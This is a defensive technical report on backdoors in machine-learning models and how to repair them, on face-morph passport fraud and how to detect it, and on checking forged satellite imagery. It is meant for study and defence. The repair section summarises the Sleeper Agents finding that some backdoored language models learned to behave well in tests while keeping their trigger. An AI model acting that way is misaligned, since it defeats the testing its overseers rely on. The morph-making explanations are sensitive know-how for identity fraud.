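*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can create backdoors that no practical test will reveal. Its most general result concerns a tester who can only give the model inputs and see its answers. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the model changes its answer only if the input carries a valid one. Without the trainer's secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof works for any classifier and assumes that the signatures are practically impossible to forge.

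A buyer who has the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read every weight and all the training data. They proved this only for certain simple models, in which most of the weights are random and training adjusts only the last step. The proof also assumes that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

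Both results rule out a universal test that could certify any model as clean. They require an attacker who controls how the model is built, so they don't apply to a dishonest labeller or to an outsider who plants pictures on the web. They also don't prove that weight analysis must fail on a modern object detector. Reese and colleagues cite the work as one reason TrojAI put more effort into repair in its final year, because a repair can work without first finding the backdoor.

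### Repairing a model

NIST measured repairs by a score called fidelity, which rewards a lower attack success rate and penalises lost accuracy:

fidelity = (success before − success after) ÷ success before × accuracy after ÷ accuracy before

If a repair cuts attack success from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76. A perfect repair would score 1.

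Some repairs leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs. A filter can reject an input that produces unusual activity inside the model, or blur a picture to try to destroy the trigger. Blurring is a poor choice for satellite imagery, where a vehicle may be only a few pixels long. SRI trained a filter on 288 traffic-sign models with known answers. It judges a new picture by comparing the activity the picture produces inside the model with the activity from 300 reference pictures. A second version corrects the activity instead of rejecting the picture, so the model can still give the right answer. The table compares both versions with pruning, which removes parts of the network.

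| Repair | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

*Results on traffic-sign models, from Reese and colleagues. Accuracy is for normal pictures.*

The last column matters because an agency will often repair a model that had no backdoor. After pruning, clean models were right only about half the time. The correction method did far better, but it depends on good reference pictures. In a separate test, replacing five of the 300 reference pictures with poisoned ones during the repair raised the attack's success rate from 18 to 26 percent.

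More careful pruning removes only the neurons that respond to the trigger and do little on normal pictures. Engineers usually then fine-tune the model on clean data to recover lost accuracy. Fine-tuning alone can weaken a backdoor, but often slowly, as Souly and colleagues found with models backdoored to switch to German. A more drastic form of fine-tuning, called selective amnesia, first trains the model on random labels until it loses both its normal ability and the backdoor, then retrains it on a small set of clean examples.

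Further training can also backfire. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave after a trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training on inputs designed to provoke the misbehaviour led some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. These models then behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

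In distillation, engineers train a new model to imitate the suspect one on clean inputs. The new model never sees the trigger, so it has little chance to learn the response to it. Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's programme manager, told SIGNAL Media that distillation was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers", but according to the programme's final report, no repair it tried could guarantee complete removal. Distillation also needs enough clean data to teach the new model everything the agency wants it to do.

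Repairs worked much less well on language models. In late 2024 the best entry on NIST's leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52 and left average attack success at 66 percent. Another entry reduced attack success to 41 percent, but the repaired models scored only 25 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, which is no better than random guessing.

An agency would also find it hard to tell whether a repair had worked. NIST could measure how often the attack still succeeded because it had planted the triggers itself. An agency can test only the triggers it has found, and TrojAI put as many as four in a single model. If engineers find one of four triggers and remove its effect, the model will pass their test even if the other three still work.

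## How face morphs are made and why two people match one photo

A face morph can get the wrong person through a border even if the face-matching software has no backdoor. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the threat to researchers with a story about a man wanted by the police who asks a good friend to help him take a cheap flight.

The friend, who has no criminal record, applies for a passport with a photo that blends both men's faces. An official compares the photo with the friend, sees a good likeness and issues the passport, which the wanted man then uses to travel. Specialists call the result a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. It passes every optical and electronic check at the border because the state issued it. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, point out that the photo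 must satisfy the official who sees the applicant and later match both men at an automatic gate. The blend can be uneven, so a morph can look almost exactly like the applicant and still contain enough of the other man to match him. The weak point is that many countries let applicants supply their own photos.

A hostile intelligence officer could use such a passport to travel under the name of an accomplice with a clean record. A watchlist search by name would find nothing, because the name, birth date and passport number all belong to the accomplice. A search using a live picture of the officer might still find him, because the morph doesn't change his face. The passport office's database would also hold a photo that resembles both men, so a later search for the officer could return the accomplice's name. If an investigator copied that photo onto a watchlist, either man could set off an alert.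 These risks follow from how the attack works, but the published accounts of real cases don't mention spies.

### Detected cases

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guide to dealing with morphs, describes their prevalence as unknown and cites three reports of real cases.

In the first case, an activist group in Germany obtained an authentic German passport in 2018 whose photo blended the faces of one of its members and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. This shows that a passport office can accept a morph, but not that anyone could have used the passport to cross a border.

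The Slovenian case involved both stages. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) says Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that officers at Ljubljana airport had detected more than 40 morphs in twelve months. Albanian citizens were using Slovenian passports to reach Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* adds that they paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros and wanted refugee status. Several passengers on one flight had already passed through automatic gates when an alert Polish border guard caught one of them.

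The third report, from Australia, is much less certain and concerns visas, not passports. Applicants for an Australian electronic visa photograph themselves with a phone app. *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, a 2025 presentation by Prince, an Australian immigration official, describes a group of applications in which different travellers' features seemed to sit in the middle of the same man's head, above the same yellow shirt. If one of the source photos had glasses, the result always had thin metal frames with the lower part missing. These are good reasons to suspect morphing software, but Prince says that "lacking ground truth we cannot be certain".

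Estimates of how many morphs have been found vary widely. Science Norway reports that European border inspectors have found more than 1,000 morphed passports. In a poll at a 2020 conference, 61 percent of respondents said their country or organisation had found between one and ten morphs in five years, while 15 percent said more than 500, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*. Several respondents may have been counting the same cases. The gap probably also reflects how hard each agency looks, because a successful morph leads to no complaint and leaves no forged document. The white paper *Facial morphing* (2019) says that at least four European countries had found genuine passports with morphed photos by then, all by chance.

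### Blending two photographs

Older methods work directly on the two photographs. Software marks matching points, called landmarks, on the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of each face. It bends both pictures until the landmarks line up, then averages the colours. The result contains real skin and features from both people, which Ramachandra (2026), in *R-FLoRA*, considers the reason such morphs often strongly resemble both.

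Flaws appear where the faces do not line up. Landmarks usually cover only the face, so the hair and ears can show a faint second outline. Small errors around the eyes can leave an iris with a double edge or two reflections. Removing these flaws by hand takes practice, but printing the photo and scanning it again, as some passport offices still do, hides many of them.

### Drawing a new face with a generative model

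Newer methods use a generative model instead of averaging pixels. The model represents each face as a list of numbers, and nearby lists produce similar faces. Software finds the lists for the two people, picks a list between them and has the model generate a face from it. Because the model creates the whole image from scratch, it avoids the ghosting caused by misaligned outlines.

The first such systems used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network generates faces and a second learns to tell them from real photographs, which forces the first to improve. The earliest GAN morphs were 64 pixels wide, whereas passport standards require at least 90 pixels between the eyes. Later versions reached 1,024 pixels but often looked grainy or washed out.

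Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, have removed much of that weakness. In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) used one to produce sharp portraits that include the hair and shoulders. On one set of faces, their morphs averaged 85 on a standard measure of portrait quality, compared with 57 for the genuine photographs. Some passport offices check the quality of uploaded photos, and such a check would have rejected many of the blurry older morphs but would be little help against these. The method sometimes produces a hand across the face or a person of the wrong sex, but an attacker needs only one good picture.

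StableMorph mainly improved how face morphs look. Its morphs fooled face recognisers, the programs that compare faces, only about as well as those made by earlier methods.

### Why both people match

A recogniser usually compares the embeddings of two photos by cosine similarity. If each embedding is an arrow of length 1, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose two people's embeddings, a and b, have a similarity s of 0.2, and the recogniser accepts a match at 0.4 or above. It would then reject either person if they presented the other's ordinary passport.

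An ideal morph would have an embedding exactly halfway between them, in the direction a + b. That sum has a length of √(2 + 2s), so the morph's similarity to the first person is

a · (a + b) ÷ √(2 + 2s) = (1 + s) ÷ √(2 + 2s) = √((1 + s) ÷ 2)

and its similarity to the second is the same. With s = 0.2, the result is √0.6, or 0.77, which is far above the threshold. In terms of angles, the two people are 78 degrees apart and each is 39 degrees from the morph, while the recogniser accepts anything up to 66 degrees. It needs that tolerance because a traveller may be nine years older than the passport photo. A threshold above 0.77 would stop this morph, but it would also turn away a lot of honest people.

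Real morphs score lower, for two reasons. Software that blends pictures does not control precisely where the embedding of the result will fall, so it usually misses the midpoint. The gate also compares the morph with a new picture of the traveller, taken in different light and perhaps years later, and not with the photo that went into the blend. Suppose the morph's embedding has a similarity of 0.8 to the ideal midpoint, and the new picture has a similarity of 0.7 to the traveller's old one. If the two losses are unrelated, they multiply:

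0.77 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.43

The morph still barely passes. For two people who look very different, with s = −0.1, the ideal similarity is 0.67, and the same losses reduce it to 0.38, so the morph fails. These figures are illustrative, but they show why look-alikes make the most dangerous pairs. They start closer together, so their morph can lose more similarity and still pass.

Resemblance also affects whether a human checker notices a morph. Ngan and Grother note that an alert official would usually notice a blend of a man and a woman, but that a morph of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is considerably harder to spot. Morphs of siblings or twins are harder still. To account for resemblance in their test sets, Kabbani and colleagues, like Ramachandra, paired people who already scored as similar on a face recogniser, so their results apply to an attacker who chooses a partner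 carefully, not to a random pair of friends.

### How often recognisers accept morphs

Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, tested 5,483 morphs against four openly available recognisers. They set each recogniser's threshold so that it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people, then measured how often it accepted a morph as a match for the people in it.

| Type of morph | CurricularFace | ElasticFace | MagFace | ArcFace |
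|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark blending (three methods) | 91–99% | 91–99% | 91–98% | 90–98% |
| GAN (two methods) | 83–89% | 78–85% | 77–84% | 71–77% |
| Diffusion (one method) | 99% | 95% | 94% | 92% |

*Share of digital morphs accepted, from Paulo and colleagues.*

A face recogniser that wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of ordinary photos of different people accepted at least seven in ten morphs of every kind. The oldest technique fooled it as often as the newest, and only the GAN morphs fooled it noticeably less often.

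Printing and scanning did not protect the recognisers. For one kind of GAN morph, ArcFace's acceptance rate rose from 71 to 89 percent after printing and a high-resolution scan, while CurricularFace's fell slightly, from 83 to 81 percent. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the process smooths away fine, unnatural detail but keeps the broad features a recogniser uses to identify a face.

The exact percentages might not hold at a border. The researchers based their thresholds on ordinary photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, and thresholds based on passport portraits could be different. The morphs also came from a fairly small group of volunteers, and the recognisers were research models, not the commercial products that most gates use. But the Slovenian passengers got through real gates, so the weakness also exists outside the laboratory.

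### Why a more accurate recogniser can be easier to fool

NIST has found that more accurate face recognisers are generally more vulnerable to morphs, Biometric Update reported from a 2022 conference.

Ordinary accuracy tests measure how well a recogniser matches two photos of one person despite changes in age, light or hairstyle, and rejects photos of somebody else. No photo in these tests shows two people at once. A morph contains much of the second person's face, so a recogniser that is better at finding a familiar face under difficult conditions is also better at finding it in a morph. In the earlier example, suppose a better recogniser raises the similarity between the traveller's old and new pictures from 0.7 to 0.9. Honest travellers benefit, but the morph's score also rises, from 0.43 to more than 0.55.

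Paulo and colleagues' results loosely fit this explanation. ArcFace, the oldest of the four recognisers, accepted the fewest digital morphs of almost every kind. But four recognisers are too few to establish a trend, and most of ArcFace's advantage disappeared once the morphs were printed.

Developers could train a recogniser to give lower scores to blended faces, so greater vulnerability is not inevitable, but it is unclear whether they are succeeding. At a European workshop in May 2026, Annalisa Franco, one of the researchers behind *The Magic Passport*, presented early results suggesting that recognisers were becoming more resistant, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. But the outlet's report on the workshop's second day, *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, says that developers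 were getting better at detecting morphs "even if facial recognition algorithms aren't".

### How well people spot morphs

People are poor at this task because they are poor at comparing strangers' faces. Most of us can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, which makes us overconfident about checking a stranger's passport. *Face morphing attacks*, a 2019 study, cites evidence that trained passport officers match unfamiliar faces about as well as university students do. People notice straight away that a morph of two celebrities looks odd, but they see a morph of two strangers as another unfamiliar face.

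In the first experiment of *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (2017), 28 untrained people looked at pairs of photos and decided whether both showed the same person. Nobody had told them about morphs, much like a border guard who has no reason for suspicion, and they accepted 68 percent of the morphs that blended two faces equally.

Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, ran a much larger test with 469 professionals from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport officials and forensic examiners. Specialists had retouched the morphs to remove visible flaws. Participants saw each suspect photo next to a trusted picture from an automatic gate, could zoom in and knew they were looking for morphs. The researchers measured accuracy by averaging the share of morphs caught and the share of genuine photos cleared, so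 guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Group | Accuracy with a trusted photo |
|---|---|
| Students | 56.9% |
| Border guards | 64.7% |
| All professionals | 64.1% |
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% |

*From Godage and colleagues.*

When 410 of the professionals judged a photo on its own, as an official handling a postal or online application might, their accuracy fell to 59.0 percent. A guard with a queue of passengers would probably do worse, because the participants could take their time and pause the test.

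Individual results with the trusted photo ranged from 20 to 99.5 percent, a far wider spread than the gaps between professions. Length of training in face comparison made no significant difference. This supports a proposal by David Robertson, a psychologist at the University of Strathclyde. At the 2026 workshop, he proposed that border agencies select "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for faces, and put them at the front of the line.

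The evidence on training people to detect morphs is mixed. Robertson told the workshop that explaining morphs to people made only a small difference, but his earlier study with Mungall and colleagues, *Detecting morphed passport photos* (2018), found that people could benefit from training. The type of morph may explain part of the disagreement. Godage and colleagues list the 2018 pictures as digital morphs without retouching, in which trained people can look for ghostly outlines and double irises. A good diffusion morph has neither, so teaching officers to look for these flaws could make them more confident without making them much better at catching a careful attacker.

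## Detecting face morphs

Software can check a photo for face morphing by examining it alone, which is called single-image detection, or by comparing it with a trusted photo of the same person, which is called differential detection. The comparison is used to check whether the suspect photo also contains somebody else's face. Differential detection is more reliable, but a passport office that accepts photos by post or online often has no trusted photo to compare them with.

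### Judging a photo alone

A single-image detector looks for traces of blending, including some that are too faint for a person to see. One approach is to measure how much fine detail a portrait contains. Any photo is a mixture of coarse patterns, such as the gradual shading of a cheek, and fine ones, such as pores and eyelashes. In natural photographs the fine patterns are weaker, and their strength falls at a fairly regular rate:

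strength = C ÷ f^α

where f is the fineness of the pattern, and C and α are numbers that the software works out for each photo. Suppose α is 1, so that the strength halves each time f doubles, from 100 to 50 to 25. The next value should be 12.5. If the software measures only 8, something has removed fine detail, and blending does this because two people's pores and hairs don't line up.

In *FD-MAD*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) used such departures from the expected strength to detect morphs. Their software examines the whole face and then the eyes, nose and mouth separately, because blending can spoil the mouth and one eye while the rest still looks natural. They trained it on computer-generated faces and on morphs made from them by one landmark method, then tested it on other kinds of morphs. The equal error rate, at which the share of morphs missed equals the share of genuine photos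 wrongly flagged, averaged 1.85 percent on one collection and 6.12 percent on another. At the second rate, a passport office would wrongly flag about 6,000 of every 100,000 genuine photos.

Other detectors start from a large vision model already trained on an enormous number of ordinary pictures. Engineers adapt it with a much smaller set of genuine and morphed faces, hoping that its broad training will help it detect unfamiliar morphs. *XSA-MAD* (Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model that matches pictures with text, and had it compare portraits with written descriptions of identity, face shape, skin texture and consistency. The adapted model's equal error rate on GAN morphs was 2.92 percent.

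Results like this often don't carry over to other morphs. MADation, an earlier detector of the same type, had an equal error rate of 1.5 percent on one set of landmark morphs and 27.9 percent on another, although both sets came from the same collection of portraits. The survey *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (2026) reports that detectors tuned to one kind of morph (landmark, GAN or diffusion) do poorly on the others.

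One way to reduce this dependence is to avoid training on morphs. *SRL-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) trained a frequency detector only on genuine portraits, so that it flags anything that departs from them. SelfMAD++ instead learns from artificial flaws that resemble those in morphs. The table compares both with two older detectors on diffusion morphs, which were absent from all four detectors' training data, and on the landmark or GAN set where each performed worst.

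| Detector | Diffusion morphs | Hardest other set |
|---|---|---|
| SRL-MAD | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| SelfMAD++ | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MAD-DDPM | 2.8% | 32.1% |
| SPL-MAD | 9.8% | 25.7% |

*Equal error rates, from Paulo and colleagues' SRL-MAD study.*

The two zeros are less impressive than they look. The test contained only about 200 genuine photos, so a detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.5 percent would have more than a one-in-three chance of raising no false alarms. The diffusion morphs were made with a three-year-old method, *MorDIFF* (2023). Image size may also have helped the detector. The official MorDIFF software produced pictures 256 pixels wide when Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki used it in *Face Re-morphing* (2026), and SRL-MAD resizes every picture to 500. If the test morphs were equally small, they would have had very little fine detail once enlarged, and the detector may have been responding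 to the missing detail instead of the blending.

### Comparing it with a trusted photo

The simplest differential detectors subtract one photo's embedding from the other's and pass the difference to a classifier. Some also look for traces of blending in the document photo. *Face Re-morphing* describes a newer method, which blends the document photo with the trusted photo and measures how much closer the result is to the trusted one. If the document photo is a morph, blending in more of the traveller should noticeably increase the similarity, whereas it should change little if both photos show the same person.

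The earlier formula for a halfway embedding gives a rough estimate of the effect. For a morph with a similarity of 0.43 to the traveller, the blend would score √((1 + 0.43) ÷ 2) = 0.85, a rise of 0.42. For a genuine but old photo with a similarity of 0.70, the blend would score 0.92, a rise of 0.22. The rise is clearly larger for the morph, but ageing also increases it, so a detector that ignored a photo's age would probably raise more false alarms on older passports.

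Jin and colleagues report that the method did well on a set of morphs made in three ways when the trusted photo showed the second person, who would use the passport. A trusted photo of the applicant would probably help less, because an uneven morph can look almost exactly like the applicant. Differential detection therefore seems better suited to the border than to the passport office.

General-purpose AI models can also compare two photos. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Ramachandra and Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on pairs of photos without training it for the task. With an instruction written by a person, it missed 70 percent of 120 morphs. The researchers then had the model write 50 instructions and chose the one that worked best on photos of a separate group of people. With that instruction, it missed 19 percent of the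 morphs and wrongly flagged none of 40 genuine pairs.

The detector caught all 40 diffusion morphs and all 40 GAN morphs, but missed 23 of the 40 landmark morphs. But Kiran Raja, a morphing researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, told the European workshop of May 2026 that diffusion morphs were the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update. Which kind is hardest probably depends on the detector, so an agency would benefit from running more than one.

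GPT-4o did best when instructed to look for blending flaws and uneven texture. The researchers didn't test whether the model made any use of the trusted photo. They recommend using such a model only as an aid to trained reviewers. An agency would also have to run such a model on its own computers, because sending photos of suspects to an outside company could reveal whom the agency was investigating.

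### Recovering the second face

With a trusted photo, software can also try to reverse the blending, which is called demorphing. If a morph is an equal blend of two aligned portraits, each of its points has the average brightness of the two:

morph = (applicant + traveller) ÷ 2

and a photo of the traveller is enough to recover the applicant:

applicant = 2 × morph − traveller

Suppose a point on the cheek has a brightness of 120 in the applicant's portrait and 80 in the traveller's. A morph that averages the two portraits has 100 at that point, and doubling this and subtracting the traveller's 80 recovers the applicant's 120. With a genuine passport photo of the traveller, the same calculation gives 2 × 80 − 80 = 80, so the recovered face still looks like the traveller. If a different face appears, the photo is probably a morph.

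Small errors can spoil the result. If the light at the gate raises the traveller's brightness to 90, the calculation gives 110 instead of 120. If the morph contains 70 percent of the applicant and 30 percent of the traveller, its brightness is 108 and the calculation gives 136. Newer methods use a generative model to draw the missing face instead of subtracting pixels. At the workshop, Raul Ismayilov of the University of Twente presented one designed to reconstruct the accomplice's face.

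*SDeMorph* (2023) attempted the harder task of recovering both faces from the morph alone. A pixel brightness of 100 could be the average of 120 and 80, or of 110 and 90, so the software has to rely on what it has learned about plausible faces. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

Demorphing could be especially useful to an intelligence agency, which may want to identify the accomplice as well as determine whether the passport is false. The agency could search its files for the recovered face. However, a generative model can produce a convincing face that isn't the accomplice's, so the agency would need other evidence to confirm a match.

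### Which method can be used where

When someone first applies for a passport by post or online, the passport office can use only single-image detection. At a renewal, it can compare the new photo with the applicant's earlier ones, but this helps only if the earlier photos are genuine. If the last passport photo was already a morph of two people, a new morph of the same two would match it well.

A border gate can use both methods, because it takes its own picture of the traveller. Some gates record a short video, which lets software ignore blurred or badly lit frames. A 2026 competition for video-based detectors drew 24 valid entries. The results were promising, though one of the researchers said the field still needed larger test datasets.

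A photo already in an intelligence file usually allows only single-image detection. The agency may not know who took the photo, what software processed it or how many times someone has copied it. Differential detection is possible if the agency also has a picture from a supervised visa interview or a border camera. A surveillance photo is a poor substitute, because bad light or an awkward angle lowers the similarity between two pictures of the same person, much as a morph does. The agency also has to be sure that the surveillance photo shows the right person.

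### NIST's evaluation

NIST's tests give a better idea than most academic studies of how detectors would perform in practice. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers have never seen, including morphs made by methods NIST keeps secret. NIST also uses far more genuine photos. A 2022 test included more than a million, along with 323 handmade morphs. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best differential detector missed 36 percent of the morphs and the best single-image detector missed 95 percent.

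In August 2025, NIST said that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100 percent of morphs at the same false alarm rate if they had trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the figure could fall to "well below 40%". The best differential detectors caught between 72 and 90 percent across different kinds of morph. Ngan and Grother say differential detectors are more consistent because they compare identities and do not look only for the flaws of a particular program.

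Mei Ngan of NIST described similar results at the May 2026 workshop. Biometric Update reported that one of the leading differential detectors caught about 72 percent of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, while single-image detectors still had trouble with new kinds of morph. NIST had by then added two diffusion methods to its tests. The 72 percent figure is at the bottom of the range from the previous August, but it isn't enough to show whether detectors had stopped improving, since it covers only one detector and the article doesn't specify which morphs were used to test it.

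NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, last updated with new results in January 2026, ranks detectors at a stricter false alarm rate of 3 in 1,000. NIST has also opened a separate test for demorphing.

### Why most flags are wrong

As with tests for backdoors, even a low false alarm rate is a serious problem when morphs are rare. Suppose a passport office has 100,000 photos, of which 10 are morphs. A detector that catches 72 percent of morphs and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine photos would find about 7 morphs and flag about 1,000 genuine photos. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged photos would be a morph. The table shows what happens when the same 10 morphs are in a smaller group of photos.

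| Photos checked | Morphs found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| 100 | 7 | 1 | 89% |

The detector is equally good in all three cases. A flag multiplies the odds that a photo is a morph by

0.72 ÷ 0.01 = 72

which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 139, but odds of 1 to 9 into 8 to 1. The group of 100 might be people who travelled with a known smuggler, or whose passports all came through one corrupt office. In such a group, a flag is strong evidence.

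An unflagged photo is weaker evidence of innocence. Of the 10 morphs in the group of 100, about 3 would go undetected among the 92 unflagged photos. The chance that any one of those photos is a morph would fall from 10 percent to 3 percent, which is not low enough to clear a suspect. An agency examining a small group can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, because a few dozen extra checks matter little compared with missing a hostile intelligence officer.

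A passport office has to consider how many flags its staff can review. If it receives 10,000 photos a day, a false alarm rate of 1 percent produces about 100 false flags. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, enough work for three or four full-time examiners. An office with time for only 30 reviews a day would need a false alarm rate of no more than 0.3 percent, the level that NIST uses for its ranking, which would make it miss more morphs. Ngan and Grother recommend setting the threshold according to how many cases staff can handle.

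At a border gate, false alarms from the morph detector add to those from the face recogniser, so more honest travellers get stopped. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency might compensate by making the recogniser slightly less strict, but it would then accept more morphs, which partly defeats the purpose. They also suggest skipping the morph check on passports from countries that photograph applicants under supervision, which seems a better option.

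Nobody knows the real share of morphs, so 10 in 100,000 is only an assumption. Ngan has suggested running the best detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases later, without stopping anyone. Staff would have to investigate individual cases rather than just count flags, because the number of false alarms would vary by chance by about 30 from one batch of 100,000 to the next, which is more than enough to hide 7 real morphs.

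### Investigating a flagged photo

Ngan and Grother set out separate procedures for a photo flagged on its own and for one flagged in comparison with a live picture. Both procedures begin with the photo itself and combine several kinds of evidence:

1. **Visible flaws.** The examiner looks for odd shapes around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and for uneven skin. Their absence doesn't clear the photo, because an attacker may have retouched it.

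2. **Moles, scars and ears.** A morph can inherit a scar from one person that the other does not have, or lose a mole that the traveller has. Ears are also worth comparing if both pictures show them. An injury since the first photo, surgery or make-up could explain a difference.

3. **Metadata.** A digital photo may carry a record of when, where and with what software someone made or edited it. A careless attacker may leave the name of a morphing program there, but a careful one would change the record.

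4. **One-to-one comparison.** Software compares the suspect photo with earlier or newly taken pictures of the person. Morphs tend to score between the usual range for one person and the usual range for two different people. The examiner needs to know those ranges for the agency's own cameras and travellers.

5. **A database search.** If a genuine applicant is renewing a passport, their old photos should come first with very high scores. A morph tends to produce slightly lower scores and may bring up two different people. On a first application, a genuine photo should match nobody, whereas a morph may match the other person if that person is already in the database.

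At a border, an officer should also take a new, high-quality picture of the traveller. Suppose a two-year-old passport photo scores 0.43 against the gate's picture, when photos of one person taken two years apart normally score about 0.75. If the new picture scores 0.72 against the passport photo, the gate's picture was probably just bad. If it scores only 0.46 against the passport photo but 0.95 against the gate's picture, the gate's picture did not cause the low score, and the passport photo looks much more suspicious.

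Some of these checks can fail for the same reason. An old photo lowers the scores of both the differential detector and the face recogniser, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. A missing mole or suspicious metadata provides more independent evidence. Fingerprints are better still, if the passport holds them, because the passport office normally takes them from the applicant in person and the second person's would not match.

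The database search is practical because many passport offices already have the software. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka add in *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms* that the search raises fewer false alarms than ordinary morph detectors. It could still flag a twin or a close sibling, so the examiner has to check whether the two people in the results are related.

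If the checks support the suspicion, the guide advises the passport office to reject the application, keep the photo and documents as evidence of possible fraud, and ask for a new photo taken under trusted conditions.

### Taking the photo under supervision

Keeping morphs out of passports is more effective than searching for them afterwards. The safest arrangement is for an official to photograph the applicant in person and send the picture directly to the issuing agency, so the applicant never has a file to alter. The agency can reduce applicants' travel by authorising trained and vetted photographers at post offices or town halls.

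Photobooths and secure phone apps are cheaper but less trustworthy. Someone could show the camera a morph on a tablet, or feed a false picture into the app. The equipment has to detect both tricks and protect the picture on its way to the agency.

Supervision only helps with new photos. If a country that issues ten-year passports adopted it today, existing passports with morphed photos could remain valid for another decade. A country also can't make others supervise their applicants' photos, and some applicants live too far from an embassy to attend in person. Single-image detection is still useful in these cases, especially if the threshold is low and anyone whose photo is flagged is invited to a supervised appointment. A false alarm then means an extra trip for the applicant rather than a refused passport.

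An intelligence agency has less control over its photos than a passport office, because many come from foreign documents, websites and informants, and it can't ask the people in them to sit for another. It can record which photos were taken under supervision and use those as trusted references when checking others. If a suspect later applies for a visa in person or crosses a cooperating country's border, the agency may be able to test the photo on file against one taken there.

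## Checking composite and AI-generated satellite and scene images

A doubtful picture of an airfield is easier to check than a doubtful portrait in one respect, because another satellite can photograph the airfield. A new photograph takes time and money, so an analyst will usually try faster, cheaper checks first. Which checks work depends partly on how the forger made the picture.

### Ways to make a false scene

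The oldest method is pasting. A forger copies an aircraft from one photograph into another, or covers a real aircraft with empty tarmac from elsewhere in the same picture. The pasted piece comes from a real photograph, so it looks convincing close up, but its light, scale or sharpness may not match the surroundings.

A generative model can instead redraw part of a real image, which engineers call inpainting. The forger marks an area and indicates what should be there, and the model fills it to match the surroundings. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions in *GDD*, a collection of 18,410 real and fake overhead images from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In one, the forger keeps the model's whole output, in which the model has redrawn even the areas that look untouched. In the other, the forger pastes only the new piece into the original, so the rest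 of the picture stays as the satellite recorded it.

A third method gives one place the look of another. Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues drew attention to it in 2021 with *Deep Fake Geography?*. They used a GAN to show a neighbourhood of Tacoma, Washington, with its own street plan but the buildings and greenery of Seattle or Beijing. The work is now mainly of historical interest, and Arndt and colleagues call its fakes notoriously poor in quality.

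Finally, a model can generate a whole scene from a written description. Some of these scenes still have obvious faults. The easiest fakes to detect in GDD included scenes symmetrical about the centre and those with grids of tiny buildings.

### Why a small change to a true image is harder to catch

Comparing an image of an invented base with a map exposes the fake. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* describes a viral picture whose layout did not match real images of the base, which suggested that AI had generated the whole picture. A real image with one aircraft added would pass that test, because its roads, buildings and coordinates are correct. The analyst has to find the change without knowing what or where it is.

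A program that gives the whole picture a single score has a similar difficulty, because almost all of the picture is genuine. In an image 1,000 pixels square, where each pixel covers half a metre of ground, a fighter aircraft 15 metres long and 10 metres wide covers about 30 by 20 pixels, or 0.06 percent of the image.

Fakes seem harder to detect when the model starts from a real image, even if it redraws the whole image. Arndt and colleagues tested five detectors on fakes from programs whose images were not in the detectors' training data. The detectors missed between 0.3 and 10 percent of the scenes that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from text, but between 42 and 70 percent of those made with RSPaint, an inpainting model that edits satellite images.

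In a separate test, software had to mark the pixels that someone had altered. Its success depended more on the method of alteration than on the size of the altered area, which was a poor predictor of difficulty.

### The Tehran Times image

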